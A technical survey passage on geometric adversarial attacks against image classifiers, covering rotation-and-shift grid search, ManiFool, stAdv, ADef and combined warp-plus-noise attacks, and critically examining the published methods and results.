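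The table gives the accuracy of networks with ordinary training. The MNIST network was a small convolutional one, and those for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were residual networks, a deeper design that was standard at the time.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random warp | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| First-order, 200 steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
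| Worst of 10 random warps | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search, 775 warps | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |
| Grid search, shifts only | 89.8% | 66.2% | 60.4% |
| Grid search, rotations only | 71.0% | 24.7% | 45.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the network labels only 2.8% of pictures correctly under every one of the 775 warps, but it labels 61% correctly under a random warp from the same range. The 2.8% figure matters for security, where an attacker picks the warp, while 61% is closer to the accuracy to expect with a carelessly held camera.

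The worst-of-10 row also shows that some pictures are misclassified under many warps and others under very few. If every CIFAR-10 picture had the same 61% chance of being classified correctly after a random warp, less than 1% would be classified correctly after all ten independent warps, but 20% were. The same calculation for ImageNet gives about 1%, but the actual figure was 48%.

Rotations caused more errors than shifts on all three datasets, but on MNIST the combination caused far more than either alone. The network misclassified 10% of digits under at least one shift and 29% under at least one rotation, so at most 39% fail under one or the other alone. The joint search raised the error rate to 74%, so at least 35% of the digits fail only when the attacker rotates and shifts them together.

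### Lost corners, black wedges and blur

A rotated picture loses its corners and gains black wedges, and either could mislead a classifier. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by putting every picture on a larger black canvas, so that no content left the frame, and training new networks on the padded pictures. Grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet, so lost content is not the main cause of the errors.

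It does seem to explain much of the damage from shifts on CIFAR-10. Shifts alone lowered the original network's accuracy by 26 points, but lowered the accuracy of the network trained on the canvas by only 8. On ImageNet the canvas made the damage worse, with accuracy under shifts alone at 28.0% with the canvas and 60.4% without it.

They also tried filling the gaps on CIFAR-10 with a mirror image of the content. Accuracy under grid search was then 5.4%, compared with 8.1% for black filling in the same test. But accuracy with black filling was 2.8% in the main experiment on the same kind of network, so the two black-filling results differ by more than the two fillings did in the same test. The attack works without black gaps, but these results don't establish which filling lowers accuracy more.

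Neither check removes the blur from bilinear sampling. On CIFAR-10, 16 of the 25 shifts include a half pixel in at least one direction, and the sampler averages most at half-pixel offsets. On ImageNet the steps are 12 pixels, so a shift should copy pixels without averaging them. The canvas result for ImageNet shifts is therefore the paper's best evidence that movement alone can cause errors, because accuracy fell from 73.6% to 28.0% with no content lost and, if the software placed the grid exactly, no blur.

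### Why the gradient misses the worst case

On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy was 62.7% after 200 gradient steps, slightly above the 60.9% for a single random warp. The two accuracies are also almost equal on ImageNet, so the gradient made the attack no stronger than its random starting point. The gradient did help on MNIST, but the attack still missed most of the failures that grid search found.

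The gap was widest for an MNIST network adversarially trained against maximum-norm noise. Its accuracy was 81.2% under the first-order attack and 1.2% under grid search. An evaluator who ran only the first-order attack would have concluded that the network was fairly resistant to rotations and shifts.

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for a few randomly chosen pictures against the angle and the horizontal shift. The plots have many separate peaks, often low ones, and gradient ascent gets stuck on a nearby peak. The MNIST plots have fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient is of almost no use in guiding the attack. They also marked the angles at which an ImageNet network misclassified each of 50 pictures. These angles don't form one continuous range, so the network can misclassify a picture at one angle, classify it correctly at a slightly larger one and misclassify it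 again beyond that.

Additive attacks behave very differently. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points, it reached similar loss values each time. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that the peaks are such an obstacle here because there are so few parameters. One plausible reason is that an attacker who can change 3,072 pixel values can nearly always find a direction that increases the loss, while an attacker who can change only three numbers has few ways around a dip. The sampler's gradient, which reflects only adjacent pixels, probably adds to the problem, but the plots don't separate its effect from the irregularity of the classifier itself.

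A shortage of steps is unlikely to explain the result, because 200 full steps of 1% would cross the whole range twice. A more serious limitation is that the attack, as described, starts from one random point per picture, while worst-of-10 tries ten. An attacker who ran gradient ascent from those same ten points and kept the worst warp found along the way could never do worse than the ten draws alone. The experiment shows only that a single gradient run is unreliable, and gradients may still be useful in a larger search.

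They may still not be worth the computation. If a backward pass through the network takes about as long as a forward pass, one run of 200 steps takes about as long as 400 queries. That is about half the time needed for the complete grid and forty times the time needed for ten random draws, which did better than the 200-step run on all three collections.

With only three parameters, an attacker therefore gains little from a spatial transformer's differentiability, the feature that distinguishes it from ordinary image-editing software. Differentiability becomes more useful as the number of parameters grows, because there are more combinations to try. Testing five values per parameter takes 15,625 candidates for an affine warp, which has six parameters, and 390,625 for a projective warp, which has eight.

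### ManiFool: the smallest warp that works

In *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017) rely more on gradients. Their algorithm, ManiFool, looks for the smallest transformation that changes the predicted label, rather than the worst transformation within fixed limits.

A picture is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. All the rotated and shifted versions of that picture form a curved surface, or manifold, in this space, with one dimension for each parameter of the transformation. ManiFool moves along the surface until it reaches a point with a different label. Each iteration has four steps:

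1. Compute the gradient, with respect to the pixels, of the gap $g$ between the score of the original label and that of a chosen rival label.
2. Project the gradient onto the plane that touches the surface at the current picture. This gives the direction along the surface in which the gap closes fastest.
3. Choose a step length that reduces the gap as much as possible, and add a fraction of the previous step to help the search past small obstacles.
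4. Convert the step into an actual warp, apply it and check the label.

The algorithm repeats this for the most probable rival labels and returns the smallest successful warp. The second step uses the formula

$$\hat{u} = -(J^{\top}J)^{-1} J^{\top} \nabla g .$$

Each column of the matrix $J$ corresponds to one parameter and gives how fast each pixel changes as that parameter increases. The product $J^{\top}\nabla g$ is the same chain-rule gradient that a spatial transformer provides. The factor in front of it accounts for how strongly each parameter changes this picture, so the attacker doesn't have to decide how many pixels of shift equal one degree of rotation.

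Kanbak and colleagues follow Fawzi and Frossard in measuring the size of a warp by the length of a path along the surface, and they divide that length by the norm of the picture. One questionable detail of the published algorithm is that each iteration warps the picture from the previous iteration. Blur from bilinear interpolation can therefore build up, and applying the combined warp once to the original may not produce the same picture or label.

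Engstrom and colleagues object that path length is harder to interpret than degrees and pixels. They also argue that, because the loss has so many peaks, it is unclear how close ManiFool gets to the result of an exhaustive search.

Kanbak and colleagues partly addressed the second point by comparing ManiFool with Fawzi and Frossard's search on 1,000 MNIST digits. The search always finds the smallest warp among the candidates on its grid. For rotations with shifts, the average warp size was 1.40 with ManiFool and 1.33 with the search, so ManiFool's warps were about 5% larger. ManiFool took 3.6 seconds per digit, while the search took 23.9. ManiFool's warps were 9% larger for shifts alone, and the difference was below 1% when scaling was added to rotations and shifts.

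Five per cent is much better than the first-order results of Engstrom and colleagues on MNIST would suggest, but the two tests differ. ManiFool can keep going until some label changes and aims at several rival labels in turn, while the first-order attack has to succeed within a fixed range of parameters. An average can also hide individual images on which the search did badly. The comparison covers only one small network and one easy dataset, so the objection still stands for ImageNet, where Kanbak and colleagues used ManiFool alone.

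Their ImageNet results are therefore better for ranking networks than for finding the true worst case. Within the VGG and ResNet families, deeper networks needed larger warps before they failed. This pattern didn't hold across families, since the 18-layer ResNet was less resistant than the 16-layer VGG.

They also trained a CIFAR-10 network for one more epoch on images warped by ManiFool. This raised its robustness score for affine warps from 1.13 to 1.78, while training on random warps of similar size raised it only to 1.55. These scores come from ManiFool's own search, so part of the rise could come from the search becoming less effective. But after the full five epochs, the network also made fewer errors on randomly warped images, a test that doesn't depend on the search.

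### Current models

No one appears to have published a rerun of the joint rotation-and-shift grid on a current vision transformer or multimodal model. More recent tests cover parts of the grid, mostly shifts.

Some early figures for shifts are easy to misread. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, reported that a fixed one-pixel change, without any search, fooled modern networks 30% of the time. Their tests included an unusual procedure of shrinking the picture and embedding it in a larger one. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, used a more natural shift. They cut a 224-pixel window out of a 256-pixel photograph and moved the window, so real scenery entered on one side as it left on the other. A random one-pixel shift of this kind changed a 50-layer ResNet's label in only 5.5% of cases.

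This way of shifting also removes the other possible causes, because it neither fills pixels with black nor averages them. Shifman and Weiss tested 1,000 ImageNet photographs on several models, including DINOv2, which was trained on photographs without labels, and open-CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions. The worst one-pixel shift an attacker could choose changed the label for 6.5% of pictures with DINOv2 and 14.6% with open-CLIP. Their headline figure of about 40% for one pixel uses a stricter criterion, which counts a picture as changed if the model ranks a different picture of the same class as most similar to it. Such a change matters for image retrieval but isn't a misclassification.

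In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) measured the accuracy of XCiT, a vision transformer, under the worst of 169 shifts of up to 6 pixels. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and relates them to each other. Accuracy fell from 82.0% to 70.9% for the larger of two versions and from 70.4% to 50.9% for the smaller. The shifts were cyclic, so content pushed off one side reappeared on the opposite side. This avoids blur and keeps all the content but puts an artificial seam in the picture.

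Michaeli and Soudry also built versions of both networks that avoid aliasing in their inner layers. These lost less than one point under the same shifts, though the larger one took seven times as long to train. Aliasing in the layers that reduce feature resolution is therefore a likely cause of much of the damage.

Multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures, have been tested less thoroughly. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) gave small open models multiple-choice questions about photographs. They tried eight horizontal cyclic shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of 30 degrees in each direction, and counted the photographs for which at least one warp changed the answer.

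| Model | Warps tried | Effect of the worst one |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (Engstrom and colleagues) | 25 shifts, up to 24 pixels | Accuracy falls from 76.0% to 60.4% |
| XCiT-Small (Michaeli and Soudry) | 169 shifts, up to 6 pixels | Accuracy falls from 82.0% to 70.9% |
| DINOv2 (Shifman and Weiss) | Window shifts, size 9 pixels | Label changes for 15.8% of pictures |
| open-CLIP (Shifman and Weiss) | Window shifts, size 9 pixels | Label changes for 34.8% |
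| Qwen3-VL-2B (Wani and colleagues) | 8 shifts; 2 rotations | Answer changes for 16.8%; 16.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B (Wani and colleagues) | 8 shifts; 2 rotations | Answer changes for 22.9%; 23.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B (Wani and colleagues) | 8 shifts; 2 rotations | Answer changes for 35.5%; 34.1% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the shifts differ in size and kind, and a changed answer is not always a new error. In 6,986 trials with Qwen3-VL-2B, rotation turned 390 correct answers into wrong ones and 262 wrong answers into correct ones, so accuracy fell by less than two points. Some questions are also about where things are in the picture, and a rotation can change the correct answer to those.

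However, testing only two angles is a very weak search. Engstrom and colleagues combined each of 31 angles with 25 shifts, and an attacker who did the same to Qwen or Gemma would almost certainly find more failures. The larger Gemma model was more accurate than the smaller one on unaltered pictures but changed its answers more often, so these results don't suggest that size alone solves the problem. Blur may again account for part of the effect of rotation, since blurring alone changed 8.0% of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers in a separate test by Wani and colleagues on 100 pictures.

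Other recent papers also report that rotation is still difficult, but they don't measure the worst case. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that pretrained models often misclassify rotated, scaled or sheared pictures. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) reports the average accuracy of CLIP and other classifiers over eight fixed rotations. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested whether leading open and closed multimodal models could recognise that two pictures show the same content after a rotation or a change of scale. Rotation was consistently the hardest. The models did best on real photographs and much worse on sketches and written characters, which give them fewer cues than a familiar object does.

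## Displacement fields: moving every pixel separately

A gradient search over one angle and two shifts often gets stuck. Xiao and colleagues instead gave every pixel its own displacement in their stAdv attack. A 299 by 299 picture then has 178,802 numbers to adjust, which gives the search far more ways to avoid getting stuck.

### The stAdv objective

Pixel $p$ of the new picture takes its value from a position displaced by $(\Delta u_p, \Delta v_p)$ in the original, by bilinear sampling. Together these pairs form the displacement field $d$. The attacker looks for the field that minimises

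$$L_{\text{adv}}(x, d) + \tau\, L_{\text{flow}}(d),$$

where the first term measures how far the network is from the wrong label $t$, the second measures how unevenly the pixels move, and $\tau$ sets the balance.

The first term comes from the Carlini and Wagner attack:

$$L_{\text{adv}}(x, d) = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} g_i(x') - g_t(x'),\; \kappa\Big).$$

Here $x'$ is the warped picture and $g_i$ is the network's score for label $i$, before conversion to probabilities. If the target label scores 2.5 and the highest-scoring other label scores 6.0, the loss is 3.5. With $\kappa = 0$, the setting in the experiments, the loss reaches zero when the target's score equals the highest other score. From then on only the second term has a gradient, so the solver smooths the field until the target's score is about to drop below another label's. The final picture therefore tends to lie very close to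 the point where the label changes back.

The constant $\kappa$ is supposed to control how confident the wrong answer must be. But in the published formula, a positive $\kappa$ would let the attack stop while the target was still $\kappa$ points behind. Carlini and Wagner use $-\kappa$, which requires the target to lead by $\kappa$ points. The two versions agree when $\kappa$ is zero, so the results don't depend on the sign.

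The second term is the smoothness penalty:

$$L_{\text{flow}}(d) = \sum_{p} \sum_{q \in N(p)} \sqrt{(\Delta u_p - \Delta u_q)^2 + (\Delta v_p - \Delta v_q)^2}.$$

$N(p)$ is the set of pixels next to $p$, here taken to be the four above, below, left and right. If only one pixel moves, by a quarter of a pixel, its displacement differs from each neighbour's by 0.25. The sum counts each pair twice, so the penalty is $2 \times 4 \times 0.25 = 2$. If the neighbours move by the same amount in the same direction, those differences disappear.

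Xiao and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.05 and minimise the objective with L-BFGS, a solver that estimates curvature from its last few steps and gradients. Storing the curvature in full would take about 32 billion numbers for a 299 by 299 picture. At each iteration, a backtracking line search starts with a long step and shortens it until the objective falls enough. The square root has no derivative where two neighbours move identically. This is the case everywhere in an unwarped picture, so an implementation that starts from one has to add a small constant under the root.

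The table gives the results on networks without any defence. The attacker had full access and chose the wrong label in advance.

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | stAdv success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 98.58% | 99.95% |
| MNIST, model B | 98.94% | 99.98% |
| MNIST, model C | 99.11% | 100.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 (0.47 million weights) | 93.16% | 99.56% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet-34 (46.16 million weights) | 95.82% | 98.84% |

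The larger CIFAR-10 network has almost a hundred times as many weights as the smaller one, but stAdv fooled it almost as easily. The attack succeeded much less often on networks with adversarial training. A gradient search on CIFAR-10 that adjusted only an angle and two shifts, rather than every pixel separately, did no better than a single random warp.

However, these rates have no displacement limit, so they measure how often the solver found a warp that worked, regardless of its size.

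### Why a quarter of a pixel is enough

To first order, the change in a pixel's value is the brightness slope at that pixel multiplied by the displacement:

$$x'(p) - x(p) \approx \nabla x(p) \cdot d(p) = |\nabla x(p)|\,|d(p)| \cos\varphi .$$

The gradient $\nabla x(p)$ points in the direction where brightness rises fastest, and $\varphi$ is the angle between that direction and the displacement. In a flat region the gradient is zero, so a small displacement has no effect. For a displacement along an edge, $\varphi$ is 90 degrees and the cosine is zero, so the pixel keeps its value because it is sampled from another point on the same edge. For a displacement straight across the edge toward the brighter side, the cosine is 1, so the value changes by about the full slope times the length of the displacement.

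Suppose brightness jumps from 10 to 200 between one pixel and the next at a vertical edge. If the last dark pixel takes its value from a quarter of a pixel further towards the bright side, it changes by $0.25 \times 190 = 47.5$ grey levels. Moving the same distance at 60 degrees to that direction changes it by half as much. The usual noise limit for CIFAR-10 is 8 grey levels, so the first movement changes this pixel by almost six times the limit.

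The sampler only averages existing pixel values, so the dark pixel can't become darker than 10. At a clean edge between red and blue, a pixel can only become a mixture of the two, whereas noise could turn it green.

The slope also affects which pixels the attack moves most. The gradient for each displacement is the network's sensitivity to the pixel's value multiplied by this slope, so it is large only if neither factor is close to zero. Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018) independently derived the same product in *ADef* and concluded that the displacements should concentrate on edges.

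Xiao and colleagues found that when stAdv made a network classify a handwritten 0 as a 2, the displacements clustered along the edge of the stroke and sometimes pointed in different directions at different places. In a CIFAR-10 image of an aeroplane, they were mostly on the aeroplane and largest near its outline. In an ImageNet photograph of a mountain bike, nearly 90% of the displacement fell on the bike, although the photograph also shows other objects.

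They read this as a sign that edges are important to the networks. But the first-order formula predicts displacements at edges for any classifier that responds to pixel values, because moving pixels within a flat area doesn't change the image. The bike is better evidence about the network. The attack left the other objects alone even though they have edges too, probably because the network's output depended mainly on the bike, though this is a single photograph.

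### What the smoothness penalty leaves free

The penalty depends only on differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels. If every pixel moves by the same amount, the penalty is zero, whether the picture shifts by one pixel or fifteen. The following table gives the penalty for several fields on a 32 by 32 picture, with displacements in pixels and four neighbours per pixel.

| Displacement field | $L_{\text{flow}}$ | With $\tau = 0.05$ |
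|---|---|---|
| Whole picture shifts by 1 pixel | 0 | 0 |
| Whole picture shifts by 15 pixels | 0 | 0 |
| One pixel moves by a quarter of a pixel | 2 | 0.1 |
| Right half shifts by 1 pixel, left half stays | 64 | 3.2 |
| The same 1-pixel difference, built up over ten columns | 64 | 3.2 |
| Whole picture turns by 10 degrees | 692 | 34.6 |

If the sampler fills gaps with black, shifting a picture by its full width makes it entirely black, yet the penalty is zero. The penalty therefore doesn't measure how similar two pictures are.

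Modest shifts can also fool classifiers in practice. Engstrom and colleagues found adversarial examples using shifts alone, and every one of them has a smoothness penalty of zero. An attacker could also add a uniform shift to any stAdv field without increasing its smoothness penalty.

The fourth and fifth rows show a different weakness. A tear, where two halves of the picture slide past each other, gets the same penalty as a gentle stretch that covers the same distance, even though a real tear through a textured area would be easy to see. The penalties are equal because the square root makes the penalty grow in proportion to each difference, so one step of 1 pixel adds as much as ten steps of 0.1. If the penalty summed the squared differences, the stretch's penalty would be a tenth of the tear's.

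Nothing suggests that stAdv usually finds long shifts. A uniform shift helps only if most of the picture benefits from the same movement, so a solver that starts near the unwarped picture will normally find something local first. But this tendency comes from the search, and the objective doesn't enforce it. Limiting the longest displacement, penalizing displacement lengths, or requiring some part of the picture to stay still would enforce it.

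Xiao and colleagues support their claim that the warps are small with sample pictures, a user study and measurements of the fields. They report root-mean-square displacements of 0.052 for MNIST, 0.0028 for CIFAR-10 and 0.00021 for 299-pixel photographs, but give no unit. The last figure can hardly be in pixels, because a shift that small would change even a black-and-white edge by only 0.05 of a grey level, which rounding would remove. If the unit is the normalised coordinate that runs from −1 to 1, the displacements are about 0.7, 0.04 and 0.03 pixels.

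These averages include pixels that barely move, so displacements at edges must be larger. The averages also come from a separate set of examples, for which Xiao and colleagues tried values of $\tau$ from 0.0005 to 0.05 to minimize deformation. The main experiment, which produced the success rates, used $\tau = 0.05$ throughout, so its displacements may have been larger or smaller.

### ADef: short steps towards another label

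ADef, which Gauksson first presented in a 2017 master's thesis, turns the first-order formula into an algorithm. It adapts DeepFool, which finds small additive noise by repeatedly treating the boundary between two labels as flat.

Let $f$ be the score of a rival label minus the score of the correct one, so that $f$ is negative as long as the network is right. Let $D(p)$ be the rate at which $f$ changes when pixel $p$ moves, which is again the network's gradient times the slope of the picture. The field closes the gap, to first order, if

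$$\sum_p D(p) \cdot d(p) = -f(x).$$

Countless fields satisfy this one equation. ADef takes the one with the smallest sum of squared displacements:

$$d(p) = -\frac{f(x)}{\sum_q |D(q)|^2}\, D(p).$$

Each pixel moves in proportion to its influence on $f$. Suppose only two pixels affect $f$, the gap is 1, and a one-pixel displacement would raise $f$ by 3 at the first and by 1 at the second. The formula gives displacements of 0.3 and 0.1 pixels, which close the gap because $3 \times 0.3 + 1 \times 0.1 = 1$. Moving the first pixel alone would require a displacement of 0.33 pixels.

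The raw field can be jagged, because neighbouring pixels often have very different influence. ADef therefore smooths it with a Gaussian filter, a weighted average over nearby pixels. Smoothing on its own would weaken the field, so the update becomes

$$\tilde d = -\frac{f(x)}{\sum_q |\alpha(q)|^2}\, S\alpha, \qquad \alpha = SD,$$

where $S$ is the filter. The filter acts twice, and the new denominator rescales the result so that it still closes the gap exactly in the first-order approximation.

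The full algorithm computes this field for several rival labels, picks the field whose longest displacement is shortest, warps the picture with it and checks the network's answer. If the answer is still correct, the algorithm repeats these steps on the warped picture. It took four to seven rounds on average. When the algorithm converges to a point exactly on the boundary between two labels, it adds up the fields from all rounds, lengthens the total by 10% on ImageNet or 20% on MNIST, and applies it once to the original picture.

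Alaifari and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the label changes and no pixel moves by more than 3 pixels in total. They calculate this total by adding the fields, which is approximate because each later field acts on an already deformed image. The averages below cover only successful attacks, and pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Network | Picture width | Success rate | Longest displacement, average | Largest change in value, average |
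|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-A | 28 pixels | 99.85% | 1.20 pixels | 0.75 |
| MNIST-B | 28 pixels | 99.51% | 1.08 pixels | 0.77 |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 299 pixels | 98.94% | 0.60 pixels | 0.20 |
| ResNet-101 (ImageNet) | 224 pixels | 99.78% | 0.56 pixels | 0.19 |

Even with an explicit limit on displacement, a field with two numbers per pixel fools nearly every undefended network, and the longest displacement is usually far below that limit. The change in pixel values is still large. On Inception-v3 it averages 0.20, or 52 grey levels, compared with a common ImageNet noise limit of 2 levels.

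Relative to image width, the displacements on ImageNet are about one-twentieth the size of those on MNIST. Alaifari and colleagues conclude that ImageNet networks are much more vulnerable. Part of the difference may come from the task, because on ImageNet the attack only had to change the prediction to the second most probable of 1,000 labels, and some of those labels are similar, such as two breeds of dog.

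On MNIST, the size of the warp depends strongly on the target label. In one example, getting a handwritten 9 classified as a 4 required a maximum displacement of 0.57 pixels, compared with 1.15 for a 7 and 2.53 for a 1. Alaifari and colleagues also noticed that some warped digits took on features of the target, such as a 4 whose top curved to resemble a 9. These images are weaker adversarial examples because a person might hesitate over them too.

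The most informative test varied the width of the Gaussian filter on Inception-v3.

| Standard deviation of the filter | Success rate within 3 pixels | Longest displacement, average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no smoothing) | 99.12% | 0.53 pixels |
| 1 pixel | 98.94% | 0.60 pixels |
| 2 pixels | 95.91% | 0.77 pixels |
| 4 pixels | 86.66% | 0.96 pixels |
| 8 pixels | 67.54% | 1.17 pixels |

Without smoothing, the average longest displacement is about half a pixel, and neighbouring pixels can move independently. This hardly moves the image's content. Each pixel becomes a slightly different blend of itself and its neighbours, so the result is much like additive noise whose strength follows the local contrast. With the widest filter, pixels several positions apart have to move nearly together, and the picture bends. The 67.54% is therefore better evidence of a weakness to geometric change than the 99.12%.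 It may also be too low, since a 3-pixel limit is strict for a smooth field on a large photograph, as Alaifari and colleagues point out.

stAdv and ADef minimise different things. The penalty in stAdv falls on differences between neighbouring displacements, and ADef minimises the squared lengths of the displacements themselves at each step. A three-pixel shift of a whole 299-pixel picture costs nothing in stAdv, but in ADef's measure it is very expensive because all 89,401 pixels move. It would nevertheless pass ADef's final check, which looks only at the longest displacement.

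ADef chooses each step without regard to later ones, so the steps may not add up to the smallest field that fools the classifier, while stAdv keeps revising one field to balance the two terms of its loss. Their success rates don't show which is stronger, because the test conditions differed. The stAdv attacks had to produce a chosen label but had no displacement limit, while those in the ADef table could aim for the easiest label but had to stay within 3 pixels.

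Both measures give the size of the displacement field, not the distance between the original and altered pictures. Very different fields produce the same picture in a flat area, so a long displacement there may be invisible. Even a short displacement across a strong edge may be visible.

### Fooling a classifier and its explanation together

Some systems accompany each label with an explanation map that highlights the parts of the picture that mattered most. A person who sees the label "goldfish" with the highlight in an odd place might become suspicious. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, developed an attack called ADV² that controls the label and the map at the same time. They built it mainly on PGD noise but also made a version on stAdv, which minimises

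$$\ell_{\text{prd}}\big(f(x'), t\big) + \lambda\, \ell_{\text{int}}\big(g(x'), m\big) + \tau\, L_{\text{flow}}(d).$$

The first term is small when the classifier $f$ gives the target label a high probability. The second is the squared difference between the map that the explanation method $g$ produces and the map $m$ that the attacker wants, here the map of the unaltered picture. The third is the smoothness penalty from stAdv. Zhang and colleagues solve for the field with Adam instead of L-BFGS. Adam is a gradient method that adapts its step size to each parameter.

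The second term complicates the gradient, in ways that depend on the explanation method. They tested four:

- GRAD highlights pixels whose values strongly affect the label's probability. The map is itself a gradient, so the attack needs a second derivative, and this is zero almost everywhere for networks built from the common ReLU unit, whose response consists of two straight lines. ADV² substitutes a smooth curve for the unit's slope during this calculation.
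- CAM combines the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, which gives usable gradients directly.
- RTS trains a second network to draw the map. The attack also has to steer that network's inner features.
- MASK searches for the parts of the picture whose replacement with noise most reduces the label's probability. Since each map is the outcome of a search, ADV² alternates between updating the map and updating the attacked picture.

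The pictures came from ImageNet, and the target labels were random. With plain stAdv, the explanation maps differed visibly from those of the unaltered pictures. With the joint objective, they were much closer to the originals, both in average pixel difference and in overlap of the highlighted areas. MASK was harder to control than the other three methods. With PGD noise, the overlap was lowest for GRAD, so which explanation method is most resistant depends on the kind of perturbation.

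Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness to a gap between the classifier and its explanation, which arises because each explanation method captures only one aspect of how the network works. In a test with PGD noise, they targeted a random wrong label and a map highlighting a random patch, and the attack produced the chosen label in 99% to 100% of cases. Maps made for one explanation method rarely looked right under another, so showing maps from several methods might expose the attack unless the attacker optimises against all of them.

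The warp version has less evidence behind it than the noise version. The label success rates in the main comparison, 96% to 100%, are for the noise version. The smoothness weight for three of the methods was 0.0005, a hundredth of the value in stAdv's main experiment, but the two weights are hard to compare because the loss terms and picture sizes differ. The experiments measure how similar the maps are, which does not show how far the pixels moved.

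### Changes to the limits in recent attacks

*ARMOR* (2026) still uses the original objective, with an adversarial loss, a weighted smoothness penalty and no norm budget, as one of several attacks on classifiers that separate real pictures from fake ones. STBA searches for displacement fields using only queries to the model, but most changes to full-access attacks concern how they limit the warp.

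*SRAW-Attack* replaces the penalty with hard limits. It divides a radar picture into a 3 by 3 mesh with one control point in each cell, and a thin-plate spline computes every pixel's displacement from these nine points. The attacker raises the loss by gradient steps and moves any point that exceeds its limit back within it. The centre point, which lies on the vehicle, has a tight limit. The eight background points have a looser one because radar classifiers tend to rely too much on the background and people are less likely to notice a distortion there.

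Limiting the centre point's movement prevents unlimited uniform shifts, because the whole picture can't shift further than that point. The vehicle can still deform, because the limit applies only to the centre point and the spline spreads the movement of the outer points across the picture. If all eight outer points move outwards, the vehicle stretches although its centre stays in place.

A single gradient through the spline was noisy, so the attack averaged gradients over several warped copies and carried over momentum from earlier steps. Averaged over eight undefended networks, it succeeded on 78.62% of correctly classified pictures, compared with 72.95% for PGD noise and 74.11% for the best alternative. The low figure for PGD makes the comparison less convincing. Zhang and colleagues reached 100% with PGD on undefended ImageNet networks, so the noise attacks on radar pictures may have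 had a tight budget or poor settings.

*AutoFFS* (Friedrich, Bieder and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of attack to plan facial feminisation surgery. It warps a three-dimensional scan of a skull until classifiers trained to recognise sex from skull shape change their prediction. The warp then indicates which parts of the bone a surgeon might reshape. The field comes from a 32 by 32 by 32 lattice of control points joined by smooth curves, so it has 98,304 free numbers, compared with about 25 million if every point of the scan moved separately.

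Two penalties keep the field smooth. One sums the squares of its first derivatives, so it penalizes a gradual stretch less than a tear. The other sums the squares of its second derivatives and is zero for any uniform shift, rotation or change of scale. Like stAdv's penalty, both are zero for a uniform shift, but the control points in the rear half of the volume are held fixed, so the whole skull cannot shift.

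The adversarial term also differs. stAdv's loss reaches its minimum once the target label's score matches the highest other score on one network, which leaves the result at the decision boundary. Friedrich and colleagues attack six classifiers at once, on the scan and on its mirror image, and their loss reaches zero only when all twelve scores are at least 4.5, a probability of about 99%. They then tested the warped scans on two classifiers not used in the optimisation. All the scans received the target label, compared with only about 71% of scans warped against a single classifier. The test set contained about 67 scans (15% of 444), so the 100% is an imprecise estimate.

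People are supposed to see the difference in the warped skulls, so the skulls are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. According to the paper, a study with human observers confirmed that the skulls showed characteristics of the target sex.

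## Combining a warp with additive noise, and one perturbation for all images

An attacker can warp a picture and then add noise to the result:

$$x' = T(x; d) + \delta, \qquad R(d) \le \tau, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

$T(x; d)$ is the image $x$ warped by the displacement field $d$, and $R$ is some measure of the warp's size. The warp and the noise have separate budgets, $\tau$ and $\varepsilon$. A final step clips pixel values to the allowed range.

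A warp and additive noise together can produce images that neither can produce alone within its budget. At the edge between brightness 10 and 200 described earlier, a quarter-pixel displacement changes the last dark pixel far more than noise of 8 grey levels could. Deep inside the dark area, a small warp has no effect, but the noise can raise a pixel from 10 to 18. An image with both changes is therefore possible only under the combined budget.

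The order of the warp and the noise also matters. Bilinear sampling is linear in the pixel values, so warping a noisy picture gives the warped picture plus the warped noise. Warped noise consists of averages of the original noise values, so it stays within $\varepsilon$. An attacker who warps first can therefore reach every picture that adding noise first can reach, and some others. For example, a half-pixel warp averages noise that alternates between $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ to zero, so this pattern remains only if the attacker adds it after the warp.

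Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, proved a similar result for noise and a change of brightness. Their attacker multiplies every pixel by the same factor, for instance between 0.9 and 1.1, and then adds noise of up to 0.03. The proof darkens the whole picture by 10% and then raises one pixel by 0.03. Noise alone can't produce the resulting picture, because another pixel that started at 0.8 is now at 0.72, a change of more than 0.03. A change of brightness alone can't produce it either, because the raised pixel has not changed by the same factor as the rest. They state the theorem for any set of starting pictures that includes a bright enough one. This is too broad, since nothing new is reachable from a set that already contains every picture, but the proof holds for a single starting picture, which is what an attacker has.

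### How the effects accumulate

In *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice* (2017), an early version of their study of rotations and shifts, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues combined grid search with PGD. For each picture, they ran a PGD noise attack at every point of the grid and kept the worst result. The grid in this version had seven values for each shift and 31 angles, so one picture required 1,519 PGD attacks for each noise budget. They also ran PGD on unwarped and randomly warped pictures.

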